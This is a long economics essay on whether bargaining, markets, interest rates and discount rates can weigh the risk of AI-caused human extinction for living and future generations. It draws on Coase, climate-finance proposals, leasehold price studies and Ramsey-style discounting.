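- The law defines who holds the right, and someone enforces the agreement.
- Whoever has to buy has something to pay with.
- Bargaining costs less than the deal would gain.

### People now alive

Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 trillion from a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the 8 billion people now alive would pay an average of $500 each to avoid that risk, they could offer the developer up to $4 trillion not to build it. Any payment between $1 trillion and $4 trillion would leave both sides better off.

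But anyone who keeps their $500 gets the same protection if the others pay. *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) describes this problem with factory soot. The homeowners together might pay enough to stop it, but none will do so alone, and organizing may cost too much. If the public held the right instead, failed bargains could lead to too little AI rather than too much. The developer would need permission from 8 billion people, any of whom could hold out for more money, and this could block even a system whose benefits far exceeded its risks. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that may block AI development because they fear displacement and cannot buy the AI shares that would insure them against it, even though the winners gain enough to compensate them.

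Paying a developer to stop might not achieve much anyway. Demsetz imagines a farmer who offers an engineer money to stop building a dam on land that everyone may use. The engineer can promise to stop, but cannot promise that no other engineer will take over. An AI developer likewise cannot promise that its rivals will stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop developers from racing, even though all of them would suffer the catastrophe. A deal among all the developers would also be hard to sustain. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches that conclusion about firms whose automation reduces demand for one another's products, though that harm is much milder than extinction.

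Paying developers to hold back could attract people into dangerous projects. Coase noted that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd to get a bigger payment for reducing it, but he considered this a manoeuvre before a final agreement. If new developers keep appearing, there may be no final agreement.

All of these obstacles are costs that can fall. Coase thought government regulation was most likely to help where smoke affects large numbers of people, because a government can impose a rule without bargaining, although he warned that governments are fallible and expensive too. AI may also lower the cost of private bargaining. *The Coasean Singularity* predicts that AI agents negotiating for people will reduce it dramatically, and Obadia (2026), writing for the UK research agency ARIA, hopes that such agents will become "our faithful representatives". Lower bargaining costs would not stop free-riding,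 but agents could collect pledges that take effect only if enough other people join.

### People who do not exist yet

The people of 2150 cannot bargain with AI developers, however low bargaining costs fall. Obadia's agents work by following their users' preferences, and people who do not yet exist have no preferences. They also have no money and cannot sign or enforce a contract.

Climate policy faces all of these problems, but if climate change stops short of extinction, there will be people in 2150 who live with the results, whereas extinction would leave no one. The most that someone will pay in a negotiation depends on what happens to them if it fails. The factory's neighbour would lose 100. For the people of 2150, failure means a 1% chance of never existing, and how much they would pay to avoid it depends on how never existing compares with being alive. P-efficiency required the same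 comparison, and economists could make it only by choosing a number for the value of never existing.

*Public debt and intergenerational ethics* (2021) mentions a way around the non-identity problem in climate policy, which is to imagine future people as disembodied souls who negotiate with us, knowing that they will be born into whatever future they agree to. This works for choosing between a hotter and a cooler planet but not for extinction, because souls who are certain to be born have nothing to fear from it. If their birth is uncertain, someone must decide how many souls take part and how bad it would be for them never to live. The total view and the person-affecting view disagree on these questions.

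### An appointed representative

A person alive today could negotiate on behalf of later generations. *The Value and Applicability of Bargaining in an Intergenerational Setting* (Howard, 2011) tests this idea in a model with two generations. The first generation uses a natural resource, and this use pollutes the second generation's world. The first can also pay for research that makes the second more productive. Without bargaining, the first generation ignores the pollution and spends nothing on research.

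Howard gives the second generation the rights to the resource, partly because it has no means of paying the first to leave the resource alone. The first generation then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to use an amount r of the resource and spend an amount A on research. The representative accepts if the second generation will be at least as well off as it would be without a deal. The smallest acceptable research budget is

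A = γT(e^(φr^(1+θ)) − 1) / ρ

T is the first generation's productivity, and γ is the factor by which productivity grows without research. ρ measures how much research adds, while φ and θ set the harm from pollution. In Howard's baseline, T = 1, γ = 1.4, ρ = 1.3 and φ = θ = 0.2, so using one unit of the resource requires about 0.24 of research. With no policy, the first generation would use 1.75 units. If it has to bargain for the resource, it does best by using about 1.15 units and spending roughly a ninth of its output on research.

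Bargaining usually produced far more total welfare than no policy, and slightly less than a tax on the resource with the revenue spent on research. But the first generation makes the only offer, so it keeps all the gains, and the second ends up exactly as well off as if the first had left the resource alone. Oddly, the first generation also does less research when research becomes more productive, because a smaller amount is enough to compensate the second.

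Critics may doubt that a government would know or care what later people want. Howard replies that a tax designed to protect them has the same weaknesses. That is a fair defence of bargaining as an alternative to taxes, but in the model the second generation exists whatever happens. Representing future people in a negotiation over extinction would be harder, because they might never exist.

Suppose the representative can veto AI systems, and a developer offers medicines and wealth that would improve every later life in exchange for permission to take a 1% risk of extinction. On the total view, with the number of later people fixed if humanity survives, the representative should accept if the offer raises their wellbeing by more than about 1.01%, since 0.99 × 1.0101 is roughly 1. A representative who held a strict person-affecting view and spoke only for later people would accept any improvement,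 even at a 50% risk, because everyone who went on to exist would have a better life and people who never existed would have lost nothing. The view the representative was instructed to take would therefore determine the outcome before any negotiation began.

A representative of future people would also need something to bargain with. A veto would have to come from a government, and granting one would be a form of AI regulation. Without a veto, the representative would have to pay developers to stop, using money from people alive today unless there were a way to charge future people.

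### Sending later people the bill

*A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) uses two islands to explain how future people could compensate present people for cutting emissions. Smog from Windward Island blows onto Leeward Island, and the wind is so strong that the Leeward Islanders cannot send any payment back. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can reduce their smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation, which can leave both islands better off. In the same way, people today leave their descendants roads and cities as well as greenhouse gases, and could leave fewer roads and cities in exchange for cutting emissions.

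Payments can also pass through a generation in the middle. Suppose generation A's emissions harm generation C, and the two are never alive together. Generation B can pay A a larger pension when A is old, and C can later do the same for B, so that C compensates A indirectly.

Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that would sell very long-term bonds to fund clean energy and compensate people who lose from the change. Savers who bought the bonds would put less into ordinary investment, so later generations would bear the cost by inheriting fewer roads and factories, but they would have a safer climate. Broome and Foley stress that this is "not literally borrowing from the future", because present governments borrow from present people and later governments repay later people.

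*Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021) simulates overlapping generations under high-end assumptions about climate damage. In the simulation, a carbon tax of $70 that rises by 1.5% a year makes every generation almost 5% better off, but only with major redistribution between generations. *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* divides the world into regions and finds that equal gains for everyone require exceptionally high payments from later people in some places. Limiting that burden to less than 10% for any generation in any region still leaves everyone at least 4% better off. But the tax does far too little unless all major emitters adopt it immediately. Payments for AI safety would have a similar weakness if some countries refused to join.

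None of this is a bargain in Coase's sense, because later people do not agree to anything. *Public debt and intergenerational ethics* concedes that the present generation can take what it wants. It defends the debt as fair because later people will probably be richer, and can bear some of the cost of a problem that people today did not entirely cause. Arrhenius, in a reply also titled *A World Climate Bank*, objects that Broome's constrained efficiency cannot show that later generations are better off, because it ignores how many people share the goods left to them. Showing that they are better off takes a moral argument, which Broome and Foley had hoped to avoid.

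Extinction makes Arrhenius's objection more serious. Suppose that governments borrow $1 trillion for a safety programme that cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. At 2% interest above inflation, they owe about $2.7 trillion after 50 years, or roughly $340 for each of 8 billion people. Out of 100 possible futures:

| Futures | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | Humanity survives | Humanity survives, and each person owes $340 |
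| 1 | Extinction | Humanity survives, and each person owes $340 |
| 1 | Extinction | Extinction, and nobody repays |

In 98 of these futures, later people would have existed anyway, and they pay for the programme but get nothing in return. Climate debt at least gives them a better atmosphere. On the total view, the one extra future in which humanity survives easily justifies the cost, because it contains billions of lives. On a strict person-affecting view, the programme benefits only people alive today, by lowering their own risk of death, so it is hard to justify making people born later pay for it.

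The debt cannot settle this disagreement, because its interest rate depends on what present lenders want in return for waiting. If lenders trusted the government equally, bonds for a useless safety programme would sell at the same price as bonds for an effective one. The debt also doesn't penalise failure, since governments have to repay it only if humanity survives.

### Would stronger property rights be enough?

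A competing explanation is that bargaining fails because property rights are weak, not because future people are absent. Governments that enforce ownership rarely last for centuries, and an AI that overthrew them could take everything. On this view, if people's rights were secure against such a takeover, they could bargain over the danger as they do over smoke pollution.

Demsetz supports part of this argument when he says that people overuse land they own in common partly because future generations have "no living agent" to make offers for them. A private owner acts as a broker between present and future, because the land's value today depends on what people will want from it later. On this account, future generations need someone alive today who profits from looking after what they will use, but they do not need to bargain themselves.

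The diagnosis fits the living fairly well. Developers currently put everyone at risk without buying anyone's permission, and clearer rights against them would help even if no one considered future people. But rights that could survive an AI takeover would require a government able to prevent the takeover, which is much of the safety the bargain was supposed to buy. Also, nobody can own humanity's survival the way they can own a field. A landowner who expects buyers in 2100 has a reason to protect the soil, but the price those buyers would pay for the land doesn't measure the value of their lives.

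## What market prices and interest rates leave out

Market prices can give people a reason to look after things they will never use again. Suppose a farmer in her last year before retirement owns a field that earns $30,000 a year. Buyers want a 3% return, so the field sells for $1 million. She could earn an extra $50,000 in her final season by exhausting the soil, but the field would then earn $5,000 a year less forever. Buyers who noticed would pay about $167,000 less for it. So she looks after the soil, even if she doesn't care about the people who will farm it later.

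This is the best argument for leaving the future to markets, since a politician in her last term has no comparable asset to sell. Share prices work the same way. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says the payments behind stock prices lie 10 or 20 years ahead on average. That is further ahead than most people plan, but well within one lifetime.

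### How far ahead a price reaches

Suppose an asset pays the same income C every year for ever, and buyers discount later income at a rate r. Its price is C/r. In year T the owner will still hold an asset worth C/r, and that prospect is worth (C/r)(1 + r)^(−T) today. Dividing by the price gives the share of it that comes from beyond year T:

share = (1 + r)^(−T)

At 3%, the farmer's field divides up like this:

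| Income from beyond year | Share of the price | Out of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.8% | $228,000 |
| 100 | 5.2% | $52,000 |
| 200 | 0.27% | $2,700 |
| 500 | 0.00004% | $0.38 |

If everyone learned today that the world would end in 200 years, the field's value would fall by $2,700, a drop that could go unnoticed in ordinary haggling. At 100 million births a year, 10 billion people would never be born for every century after that date.

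A nearer danger does affect the price. A 1% chance that everyone dies tomorrow lowers the field's price by 1%, or $10,000. If humanity had only another century anyway, the same danger would lower the price by $9,480, so all the generations after that century account for the remaining $520.

Even within the first century, a price depends on what people will pay, not on how well they live. Crowded, hungry people might bid up the rent of a field that a smaller, happier population would leave unused. The land would then sell for more today if buyers expected the worse future.

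### What buyers pay for rent a century away

The 3% is an assumption, and few assets last long enough to test it. Housing in Britain and Singapore is an exception. Buyers there can get a freehold, which lasts forever, or pay up front for a leasehold, which returns to the freeholder after a term such as 99 or 999 years. A freehold flat and an identical one with 100 years left on the lease provide the same home for a century, so any gap between their prices is what buyers pay today for the rent from year 100 onward.

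*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) measured this gap in almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013. It compared flats sold in the same postcode area in the same month, and adjusted for size, age, condition and other features.

| Years left on the lease | Price compared with a freehold |
|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% lower |
| 100–124 | 10% lower |
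| 125–149 | 8% lower |
| 150–300 | 3% lower |
| 700 or more | About the same |

The pattern looked similar in Singapore. In about 380,000 private sales, homes with 96–100 years left on their leases cost 11.8% less than freeholds, and homes on 999-year leases cost the same as freeholds.

These gaps are much larger than the usual returns on housing would suggest. If buyers discount rents at a rate r and expect them to grow at a rate g, the standard formula for growing income gives a gap of e^(−(r−g)T) at T years. Giglio and colleagues put r at 6.5% and g at 0.7%, so a 100-year lease should cost only 0.3% less than a freehold. The actual gap of 10–15% implies that buyers discount rent a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

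Giglio and colleagues checked whether leasehold flats were simply worse by looking at 29,000 London rental listings, and found that landlords asked for similar rents whatever the length of the lease. A later replication, *Rates of discount past* (Silva and Szumilo, 2026), used public records for the same places and years and found the same basic pattern in prices. But the pattern disappeared in comparisons of flats within the same building, or after accounting for each lease's original length. Buyers may therefore have been paying for better buildings rather than for the distant future. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) used older sales and estimated a discount rate of around 3% at 100 years, after rent growth. At that rate, rent from beyond year 100 would be worth about 5% of the price, as in the farmer's field.

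Even if the lower rate is right, it would show that buyers value distant rent, which they can do without caring about distant people. Someone who buys a flat with 100 years left on the lease may expect to sell it in ten years to a person who will get 90, and that expected sale is reason enough to pay more for a longer lease. Buyers also paid no detectable amount for rent from year 700 onward, so news that the world would end in 700 years should barely change house prices.

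### Insurance that the unborn cannot buy

People share most large risks by trading them. A homeowner pays an insurer, and a company sells shares so that thousands of investors each carry a little of its risk. But nobody can trade with people who are not yet born. Economists study the consequences with overlapping-generations models, in which each generation is alive at the same time as only a few others.

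Gordon and Varian (1985), in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing*, imagine workers who save their wages and receive a random gain or loss on their savings. The result arrives after the previous generation has died and before the next is born, so each generation bears its own risk alone. If n generations could split every gamble equally, each would bear 1/n of each of n gambles. The variance of its income, a measure of how widely it swings, would fall from s to s/n. For gambles that add or subtract $10,000, sharing among ten generations would cut the typical swing to about $3,200.

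Later generations would gain from joining such a scheme, but by the time they could agree to it, they would know how the earlier gambles turned out and would refuse to share the losses. An agent could not join on their behalf either. No law could force them to accept the agent's losses, so the agent would have no incentive to pass on the gains. A government may be able to bind them, for example by borrowing during a war and leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt.

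How much do people lose because this market is missing? Ball and Mankiw (2007), in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing in the Spirit of Arrow, Debreu, and Rawls*, suppose that every generation ever to be born could meet before the beginning of time and trade. In their simplest case, only one generation faces a risk. Suppose savings normally double over a lifetime, but that generation's savings will grow by a factor of either 2.8 or 1.2, with equal chances. Their equations then give the following consumption per person:

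| | Generation at risk, good luck | Generation at risk, bad luck | Later generations, after good luck | Later generations, after bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the living can trade | 2.80 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Everyone trades before birth | 2.30 | 1.53 | 2.50 | 1.67 |

The generation at risk gives up part of its good outcome to make its bad outcome less bad. Later generations take on risk they did not have before, and in return their average outcome rises from 2 to 2.08. Before the outcome is known, everyone prefers the second row, but no real market can produce it.

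In this thought experiment, all the traders know when they will be born. Those whom extinction would leave unborn would want to buy prevention rather than insurance, because insurance moves goods from lucky outcomes to unlucky ones, and after extinction there would be nobody to receive them. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh calls the lack of a way to buy that prevention "the missing market for survival".

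### The altruism of living people

The interests of the unborn can affect a price only if living people pay for prevention on their behalf. Many people care about posterity, but their concern may fade quickly over generations. If each generation gives its children's wellbeing half the weight of its own, and cares about later descendants only because its children do, the tenth generation from now gets about a thousandth of the weight that people today give themselves.

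The British survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues suggests that people care about humanity's long-term future but often overlook it. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. People buying land or bonds get no such reminder. Participants also ranked the outcomes without spending any money, so the survey can't show how much anyone would pay to prevent extinction.

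The payments would have to be enormous to match the total view. A 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 1 billion future lives over the next thousand years. If all 8 billion people now alive would each give $100 to remove that risk, purely for the sake of future generations, they would raise $800 billion, or $800 for each expected life lost. Valuing those lives at $10 million each, roughly the figure US policy uses for living people, would require $1.25 million from everyone alive.

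On a person-affecting view, nothing is wrong with the smaller sum, because the $100 reflects a preference of living people that deserves the same weight as their other preferences, and there is no further loss to count. Even so, free-riding would make the $100 hard to collect.

### Interest rates as a sign of fear

Financial markets might still reveal how much danger investors see. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation, would rise sharply if investors expected AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or don't expect to survive, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

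Suppose a saver will lend $100 in return for $102 a year later. She then comes to believe there is a 1% chance of extinction before the loan is due. Repayment would be useless to her if that happened, so she now wants $102 divided by 0.99, or about $103.03. The interest rate she requires has risen by about one percentage point, the same as the yearly risk.

A saver who faces a 1% chance of extinction still plans for the futures in which humanity survives, but she wants compensation for the chance that her saving is wasted. Halperin adds the condition that savers don't want to leave money to others. This condition matters when only the saver might die, because her heirs could still use the money, but extinction would kill the heirs too.

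The effect on interest rates depends on how soon people expect extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, with the same risk each year, comes to about 0.35% a year. That would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate on a 30-year bond, and a 5% chance would add less than 0.2. A widespread belief that extinction is likely and close could therefore show up in interest rates, but the effect of the risk levels that many AI researchers report would be hard to distinguish from ordinary rate movements.

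In the 2023 post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. Halperin called this the highest in 20 to 25 years, but still within historical norms and far below what he would expect if investors foresaw 30% annual economic growth.

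Rates then rose further. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed in September that most of the increase in 10-year US yields since late February came from real rates. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

Interest rates can rise even if nobody fears extinction. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Companies that borrow to build data centres push up rates whatever their lenders think about extinction. Competition for wealth could also raise rates. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), the richer a household is when transformative AI arrives,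 the more of the automated labour it controls. Households therefore compete to build up wealth before then, which raises interest rates substantially even if none of them fear death.

A more direct test is to see what happens to bond yields when AI companies release new models. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Signs of faster progress therefore went with lower yields, whereas growing fear of extinction should raise them.

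In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average AI release lowered the yearly probability that investors assign to an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. Thirty such falls add up to almost 3 points. Unless investors' expectations recovered between releases, they must have started with a yearly probability of at least about 3%, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that don't involve extinction. AI might enrich wealthy households that save a lot and want safe bonds, or it might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence for the falls is also weaker over 30 trading days than over 15, and the 30-day result does not pass their correction for testing many bonds at once.

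The results also depend on which model releases a study includes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term yields fall after closed releases and rise after open ones, in which the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. A sample of mainly closed models therefore can't show how investors feel about AI as a whole.

Investors who think the market underestimates the risk of extinction also have little power to correct it. A trader who bets against a market's mistake can usually collect if she turns out to be right, but no one can collect after an extinction. She can bet that long-term bonds will fall in price, but she profits only if other investors start to fear extinction while she still has time to spend the money.

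Even if investors judged the risk perfectly, they would fear only their own loss. The saver who wanted $103.03 would ask for the same amount whether extinction cut off one more generation or a million years of them. People with large savings also influence the rate far more than people with none. When fear raises interest rates, it makes the distant future count for less in every other price. If it added one percentage point to the 3% return that buyers want from the farmer's field, the price would fall to $750,000, and the share of the price from beyond year 100 would drop from 5.2% to 2%.

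## How discount rates shrink distant generations

A government that discounts lives at 3% a year gives almost no weight to people who will live more than 200 years from now, even if it accepts that extinction would be a loss to them. Similarly, buyers who discount rent at that rate pay almost nothing for what a field will earn after 200 years.

### What compounding does to lives

At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit of 1 today counts the same as a benefit of 1.03 next year, 1.03² the year after, and 1.03^t in year t. With a discount rate of r, one unit of benefit in year t therefore has a weight today of

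1 / (1 + r)^t

The table shows how many lives at each date count for as much as one life today. The weight of a single future life is 1 divided by that number.

| Years from now | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 19 | 132 | 868 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 369 | 17,300 | 753,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 2.6 million | 39 billion | 490 trillion |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 6.9 trillion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |

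At a constant discount rate, 8 billion future lives eventually count for less than one life today. If the annual rate is r, this happens after t years, when (1 + r)^t passes 8 billion. That takes about 770 years at 3%, 470 years at 5% and 340 years at 7%. An official who applied the 7% rate to lives would therefore save one person today rather than 8 billion people in 2370.

In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh says that a 5% discount rate applied to lives makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people now alive. This is correct, since Columbus died in 1506 and 1.05^520 is about 104 billion, or thirteen times today's population. At 3%, he would be worth only 4.7 million people alive today. An official in 1506 who discounted future lives at 5% would have valued Columbus above everyone now alive, so the example holds even if a defender of discounting replies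 that policy only looks forward.

If N people are alive every year for ever, the discounted total of their years of life is N/r, by the same formula that gave the price of the farmer's field. At 3%, N/r is about 33N, so the entire future is worth about 33 years of the present population's lives. If the population rose tenfold in year 500 and stayed there for ever, the total would grow by about one hour of the present population's lives.

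Discounting at 3% also removes most of the disagreement between the total view and the person-affecting view. If everyone now alive has 40 years left, those years are worth 23 after discounting. Counting all later generations raises the loss from 23 years to 33. Without discounting, it would raise the loss from 40 years to an unlimited number.

### Richer people and later people

There are two quite different reasons to discount, and economists combine them in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician:

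r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives wellbeing less weight just because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar does about η% less good.

The derivation of the formula starts by assuming that an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c. If consumption grows at a rate g, that value is multiplied by e^(−ηgt) over t years. Pure time preference multiplies it by a further e^(−δt). The product is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the dollar loses value at a rate of δ + ηg a year.

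With η at 1.5, growth at 2% and no pure time preference, r is 3%. After a century of such growth, people are about seven times as rich, and an extra dollar does them roughly a twentieth as much good. That matches the 3% column of the table, even though everyone's wellbeing has counted equally. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered this part of the formula fairly uncontroversial. He wrote in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) that we have less reason to make sacrifices for people who will be better off than we are. If later people were going to be poorer, g would be negative and the same reasoning would favour them.

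Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, insisted that discounting money is different from discounting happiness. Someone who can lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because she can exchange one for the other, but this doesn't mean she cares less about next year's happiness.

Economic growth is a reason to discount an extra dollar for richer people, but extinction takes away whole lives, and richer lives probably contain more wellbeing. Suppose wellbeing is the natural logarithm of consumption, measured in multiples of subsistence. Someone who consumes 10 times subsistence has a wellbeing of 2.3. After a century of 2% annual growth, their successor consumes 72 times subsistence and has a wellbeing of 4.3. An extra dollar does the successor only a seventh as much good, but each year of life the successor loses contains nearly twice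 as much wellbeing.

The same is true if the government measures lives in dollars. The dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c), its wellbeing divided by the wellbeing that an extra dollar would bring. As people get richer, u′(c) falls, which raises the dollar value of their lives by exactly the factor by which ηg discounts each dollar. The two effects cancel, leaving only δ. An official who values every life at $10 million forever and discounts the money at 3% therefore omits the rise in the dollar value of life. Leigh similarly accepts rates of 3–5% for income, but not for the survival of future generations.

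Another argument for discounting lives at the rate of interest is that a government could invest $1 million at 5% instead of spending it on safety, and in a century its successors would have $132 million to spend on saving lives. This is a sensible reason to delay some flood defences, but not efforts to prevent extinction, because after extinction no one would be left to spend the money or be saved by it.

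### The case against pure time preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness "from the universal point of view". Sidgwick made one exception, for uncertainty about whether later people will exist. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination.

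Ramsey could sound different in private, and once told a Cambridge discussion group that the end of the world was so far off that its present value at compound interest was "almost nothing". Arrow takes this as a sign that Ramsey agreed with discounting when in a less moral mood. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* point out that the talk came before the 1928 paper, so Ramsey may have changed his mind.

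Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit illustrated the objection in their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They imagined a person who has just turned 21 and learns that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Cowen and Parfit argued that the usual reasons for discounting are about other things, such as growth or uncertainty, which only roughly track the passage of time, and that we should count each of those directly.

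The best ethical argument for a positive δ may be partiality. Moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero, but Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that they may have neglected the reasons people have to favour those close to them. Parents may put their own children before strangers, so perhaps a generation may put itself and its near descendants before people in the far future. Parfit had objected that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may buy a present for their own daughter rather than a stranger's, but may not poison the stranger's daughter to benefit their own.

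Partiality also doesn't compound. Someone born 500 years from now is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 300 years, yet at a 3% discount rate the later person counts for 1/369 as much. Arrow's version of partiality avoids this problem because each generation gives extra weight to itself and treats all distant generations alike. He cites a 1994 survey about life-saving programmes in which people gave benefits 100 years away only slightly more weight than benefits 200 years away.

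Favoring living people by a fixed ratio can still leave future generations with a great deal of weight. If every person not yet born counted for a tenth as much as a living person, the 100 billion people born over the next thousand years would count as 10 billion, still more than everyone now alive. Discounted at 3% a year instead, they would count as 3.3 billion.

Arrow adds that generations with these attitudes would still save as if they discounted at a constant rate, because each knows that the next will also favour itself. He treats this as a foundation for positive pure time preference. It seems to work better as an explanation of how people save, since no generation in his model thinks that people in 2500 matter less than people in 2300.

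### What a zero rate would demand

The strongest argument for a positive δ comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In Arrow's simplified version, only people alive today can make a certain investment, and each dollar they give up produces, say, one cent a year forever. Their loss is finite, but if later wellbeing counts in full, the gains to later generations add up without limit. So people today should keep giving up more until they have almost nothing left.

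The conclusion is less extreme if every generation can invest, but Arrow still finds it unacceptable. With δ at zero, the ideal share of income to save is 1/η. He cites estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, so each generation should save at least two-thirds of its income. In Ramsey's earlier example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow tentatively settles on a δ of about 1%, at which the endless future is worth 100 years of the present population's lives.

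These figures depend on η as much as on δ. If investments return μ a year, the ideal saving rate in the encyclopedia's version of the model is

s = (μ − δ) / (ημ)

The first three rows below are the encyclopedia's results for values that well-known climate economists have used, with a return of 5%. The last row applies the same formula with a higher η.

| Values | δ | η | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
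| William Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| William Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Nicholas Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |
| Stern's δ with a higher η | 0.1% | 3 | 33% |

So a near-zero δ does not have to mean extreme saving. An η of 3 is a strong assumption, since it means an extra dollar does only an eighth as much good for someone twice as rich. But the model also exaggerates the need to save, because it leaves out technological progress. If new inventions will make later people richer anyway, present people can save less for them.

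Cowen and Parfit made the more basic reply that if there is a limit to what one generation must sacrifice, we should state it openly and not pretend that later people matter less. Someone can believe that a stranger's life is worth as much as her own without owing the stranger two-thirds of her income. Arrow himself comes close to this view when he concludes that people need not comply fully with an impartial morality. Then δ can stay at zero when we measure what extinction would destroy, and a separate principle can limit what anyone must sacrifice to prevent it.

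Koopmans also had a formal argument. Suppose we rank endless futures under two conditions: tiny changes in wellbeing make only tiny differences to a future's value, and a future ranks higher if someone in it is better off and nobody is worse off. Koopmans and, later, Peter Diamond showed that no ranking can meet both conditions and also treat all generations equally. This is a problem for anyone who wants to sum wellbeing over an infinite future, but it offers little support for a rate of 3%, because any δ above zero meets the conditions. At 0.001%, the endless future would be worth 100,000 years of the present population's lives.

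### Rates from markets and from citizens

Nordhaus would infer discount rates from how people save and invest instead of deriving them from philosophy. Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used a δ of 0.1% and called for sharp, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2007) argued that this conclusion does not hold under assumptions consistent with market interest rates and savings rates.

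In Nordhaus's best-known example, described in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onward. Using Stern's method, Nordhaus calculates that it would be worth paying 15% of the world's annual consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. He calls this completely absurd, and it does seem strange to ask people today to pay so much to spare richer future people a loss they would barely notice. But the example is persuasive because the loss is so small. If the wrinkle killed everyone in 2200, paying 15% of one year's consumption to remove it would not seem absurd.

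It is also unclear which market rate Nordhaus's method should use. At 2% growth, Stern's overall discount rate was 2.1% above inflation. Crooked Timber's *Close to zero* (2006) pointed out that this was slightly higher than the real return on US government bonds at the time. Arrow notes that short-term US Treasury bills returned about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while studies of corporate investment led the US government to use rates as high as 10%. A benefit of one dollar in fifty years is worth 61 cents today at a 1% rate and less than a cent at 10%.

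Even if everyone agreed on a market rate, it would not determine δ. Suppose the rate is 3% and growth is 2%. Then δ must be 1% if η is 1, but zero if η is 1.5. The same interest rate is therefore compatible with an endless future worth 100 years and with one of unlimited value. Market rates also come from people trading on their own behalf, and people who will live in 2500 cannot take part.

Another argument for positive δ is that governments in a democracy should do what citizens want, and citizens care more about the near future. If officials set δ to zero because philosophers told them to, they would be spending voters' money on aims the voters reject. This argument is especially strong on a strict person-affecting view, because merely possible people have no interests for voters to neglect.

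Saving behaviour is a poor guide to what citizens want. Arrow describes work from the 1960s by Amartya Sen, Stephen Marglin and Robert Lind, who thought that people care about other people's descendants as well as their own. Someone like that may save little alone, since one person's savings barely help the next generation, and still vote for a policy that makes everyone contribute. Cowen and Parfit add that voters' right to choose the discount rate doesn't make their choice correct. A voter who wonders how much future people matter cannot find the answer by asking how she will vote.

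### A planner's choice between growth and survival

The choice of δ can determine whether advanced AI is worth building. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner with two options. In one, humans keep making the important decisions, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the other, AI takes over those decisions and consumption grows by as much as 30% a year, but humanity may die out.

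The planner adds up discounted wellbeing over time, and wellbeing depends on consumption C:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

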